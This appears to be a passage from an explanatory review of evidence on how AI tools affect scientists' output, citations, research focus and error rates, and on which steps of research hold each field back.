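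Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mostly social science). The gains were largest for people who were probably writing in a second language. Output rose by 43% on arXiv and about 89% on each of the other two for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that much of the help was with writing, which is only one step of research.

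The method follows the same authors over time, so it avoids some of the problems of comparing early adopters with everyone else. But an author who writes unusually many papers in a month is also more likely to have one flagged that month. A burst of output could therefore cause the apparent adoption, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't tell which coauthor used the model. Their data end before reasoning models and coding agents appeared, so current tools might have a larger effect.

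In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues report much larger differences. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research teams 1.37 years earlier.

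The factor of three comes from comparing different people, so it may not reflect a gain in productivity from AI. Scientists who use AI may work in larger teams, richer laboratories or faster-growing fields, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Such differences mattered in the social-science trial, where most of the early adopters' advantage disappeared when access was random. Hao and colleagues also count older kinds of machine learning as AI, so the factor of three is not an estimate of what chatbots or agents do.

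The same study found that AI users as a group work on a narrower range of topics. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* puts the reduction at 4.63% and the drop in engagement between scientists at 22%. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that AI helps most where data are already plentiful, so scientists move towards established topics. The reduction in range is small, but it could still be harmful if the missing topics are the ones that open new fields, and the study can't show whether they are.

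If AI made each adopter so much more productive, the total number of papers should eventually jump. In June 2026, Brand found a clear jump in only one large arXiv category, papers about AI, which had more than quadrupled in recent years. Other fields had sped up a little at most.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Kusumegi and colleagues. If a quarter of authors adopt AI and each writes 36% more, a field's output rises by only 9%, which is easy to miss in a total that grows every year. Some of the increase per author could also come from larger teams, which explain most of the growth in output per author that Brand found.

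Brand also tested whether AI was improving the papers themselves. AI reviewers checked 4,800 proofs for mistakes that a good model should catch. Errors should have become rarer if scientists were using such models to check their work before posting it, but the error rate seemed to rise slightly in 2025, and some of the mistakes were in simple algebra. The share of papers that link to their code kept growing, but no faster than before ChatGPT. Brand suspects that scientists are slow to adopt the tools, have limited attention for the results and can't afford enough computing power. Most of these data come from before AI began to solve famous open problems, so they are weak evidence about the second half of 2026.

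### Could more papers mean less progress?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that AI may widen an existing gap between the production of papers and scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production–progress paradox. They compare making papers easier to produce to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth causes the delay. Requarth repeats the comparison in *AI won't fix a broken system*.

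Part of their argument is that researchers can read only so many papers, and when there are too many they fall back on work that is already famous. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 50 are important, and its researchers can read 200 closely. If they choose at random, they find 10 of the important ones. Now suppose AI doubles the total to 2,000 but raises the number of important papers only to 60. Researchers who read 200, still choosing at random, now find 6, so the field learns less even though it has produced more good work.

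Kusumegi and colleagues' evidence partly supports this. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. This means readers have lost a clue they used to sort papers, just as the number of papers is growing. It doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

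After Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers than those who came from Google, and they opened books 26% more often. Authors who adopted language models also cited slightly newer work than before, and it was no better known. These findings count against Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that AI could make attention even more unequal, as search engines seem to have done. AI may flood a field with papers while also helping people look beyond the best-known ones.

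Narayanan and Kapoor's second concern is errors. Most uses of AI in research involve software, and few reviewers check a paper's code. Even before chatbots, mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. If other scientists build on such papers, faster work at one step creates extra work later. AI could help prevent errors, but Brand's result on proofs suggests that scientists don't yet use it much for this.

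They also worry that AI will supply answers without understanding. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions accurately using a theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so better predictions alone would not have led them to abandon it. More recently, the mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. Interesting questions remained, but newcomers found his results hard to follow and thought there was little credit left to earn. An AI that settles a field's famous problems could have the same effect.

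Discoveries may be getting harder, with the growth in researchers and papers just enough to keep progress steady. So the paradox alone doesn't show that too many papers slow science down. Narayanan and Kapoor think the growing difficulty of discoveries explains at most part of the slowdown, because new tools keep opening new fields. But research productivity has also fallen steeply in computer chips, where companies care whether the chip works and papers matter much less, so too many papers are unlikely to be the main cause there.

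*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* argues that if research is getting harder, making it easier is part of the remedy. Scientists face more literature, larger data sets and an overloaded review system, and AI may eventually make every step of research easier, including the later ones. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it discusses the language models of mid-2025, while the predictions of rapid progress concern very different future systems. Mathematics has since provided some support for this objection, because proof-checking software has removed much of the delay in checking proofs, which was one of the field's bottlenecks.

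Their warning still fits the social sciences fairly well, because a coding agent has so far led to more projects but no clear increase in papers. Social scientists seem to share some of the concern. In Anthropic's early survey, 88% thought AI would make researchers more productive at writing publishable papers, but 70% were more optimistic about that than about AI's effect on their field.

### Which step holds each field back?

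The evidence so far suggests that AI speeds up different steps in different fields, and that work then piles up at the next slow step.

| Field | Where a speed-up shows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | solving problems that people have already posed | understanding the proofs |
| Computer science and statistics | coding, data analysis and the number of papers about AI | checking results and running large experiments |
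| Quantitative social science | starting projects | getting data and writing |
| Biology and chemistry | reading, writing and generating hypotheses | laboratory experiments |
| Drug development | finding and designing candidates | tests in patients |

Computer scientists have adopted AI the most. They make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code. Their work also comes closest to the conditions that helped mathematics, since a program can often test another program within seconds. Even so, the potential gain from present AI is only about two-fold in Anthropic's model, partly because people would still do about half of the work.

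The bottleneck is clearest in biology and chemistry. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, 44% of scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. To check a prediction about a protein, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou of Stanford University, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can so far automate little beyond some chemistry experiments. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be extremely expensive.

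A backlog of hypotheses has some value because scientists can test the most promising ones first. But as with drug candidates, a better way to rank the list helps much more than a longer list. AI that predicts which experiments will succeed could therefore help a laboratory more than AI that suggests additional experiments.
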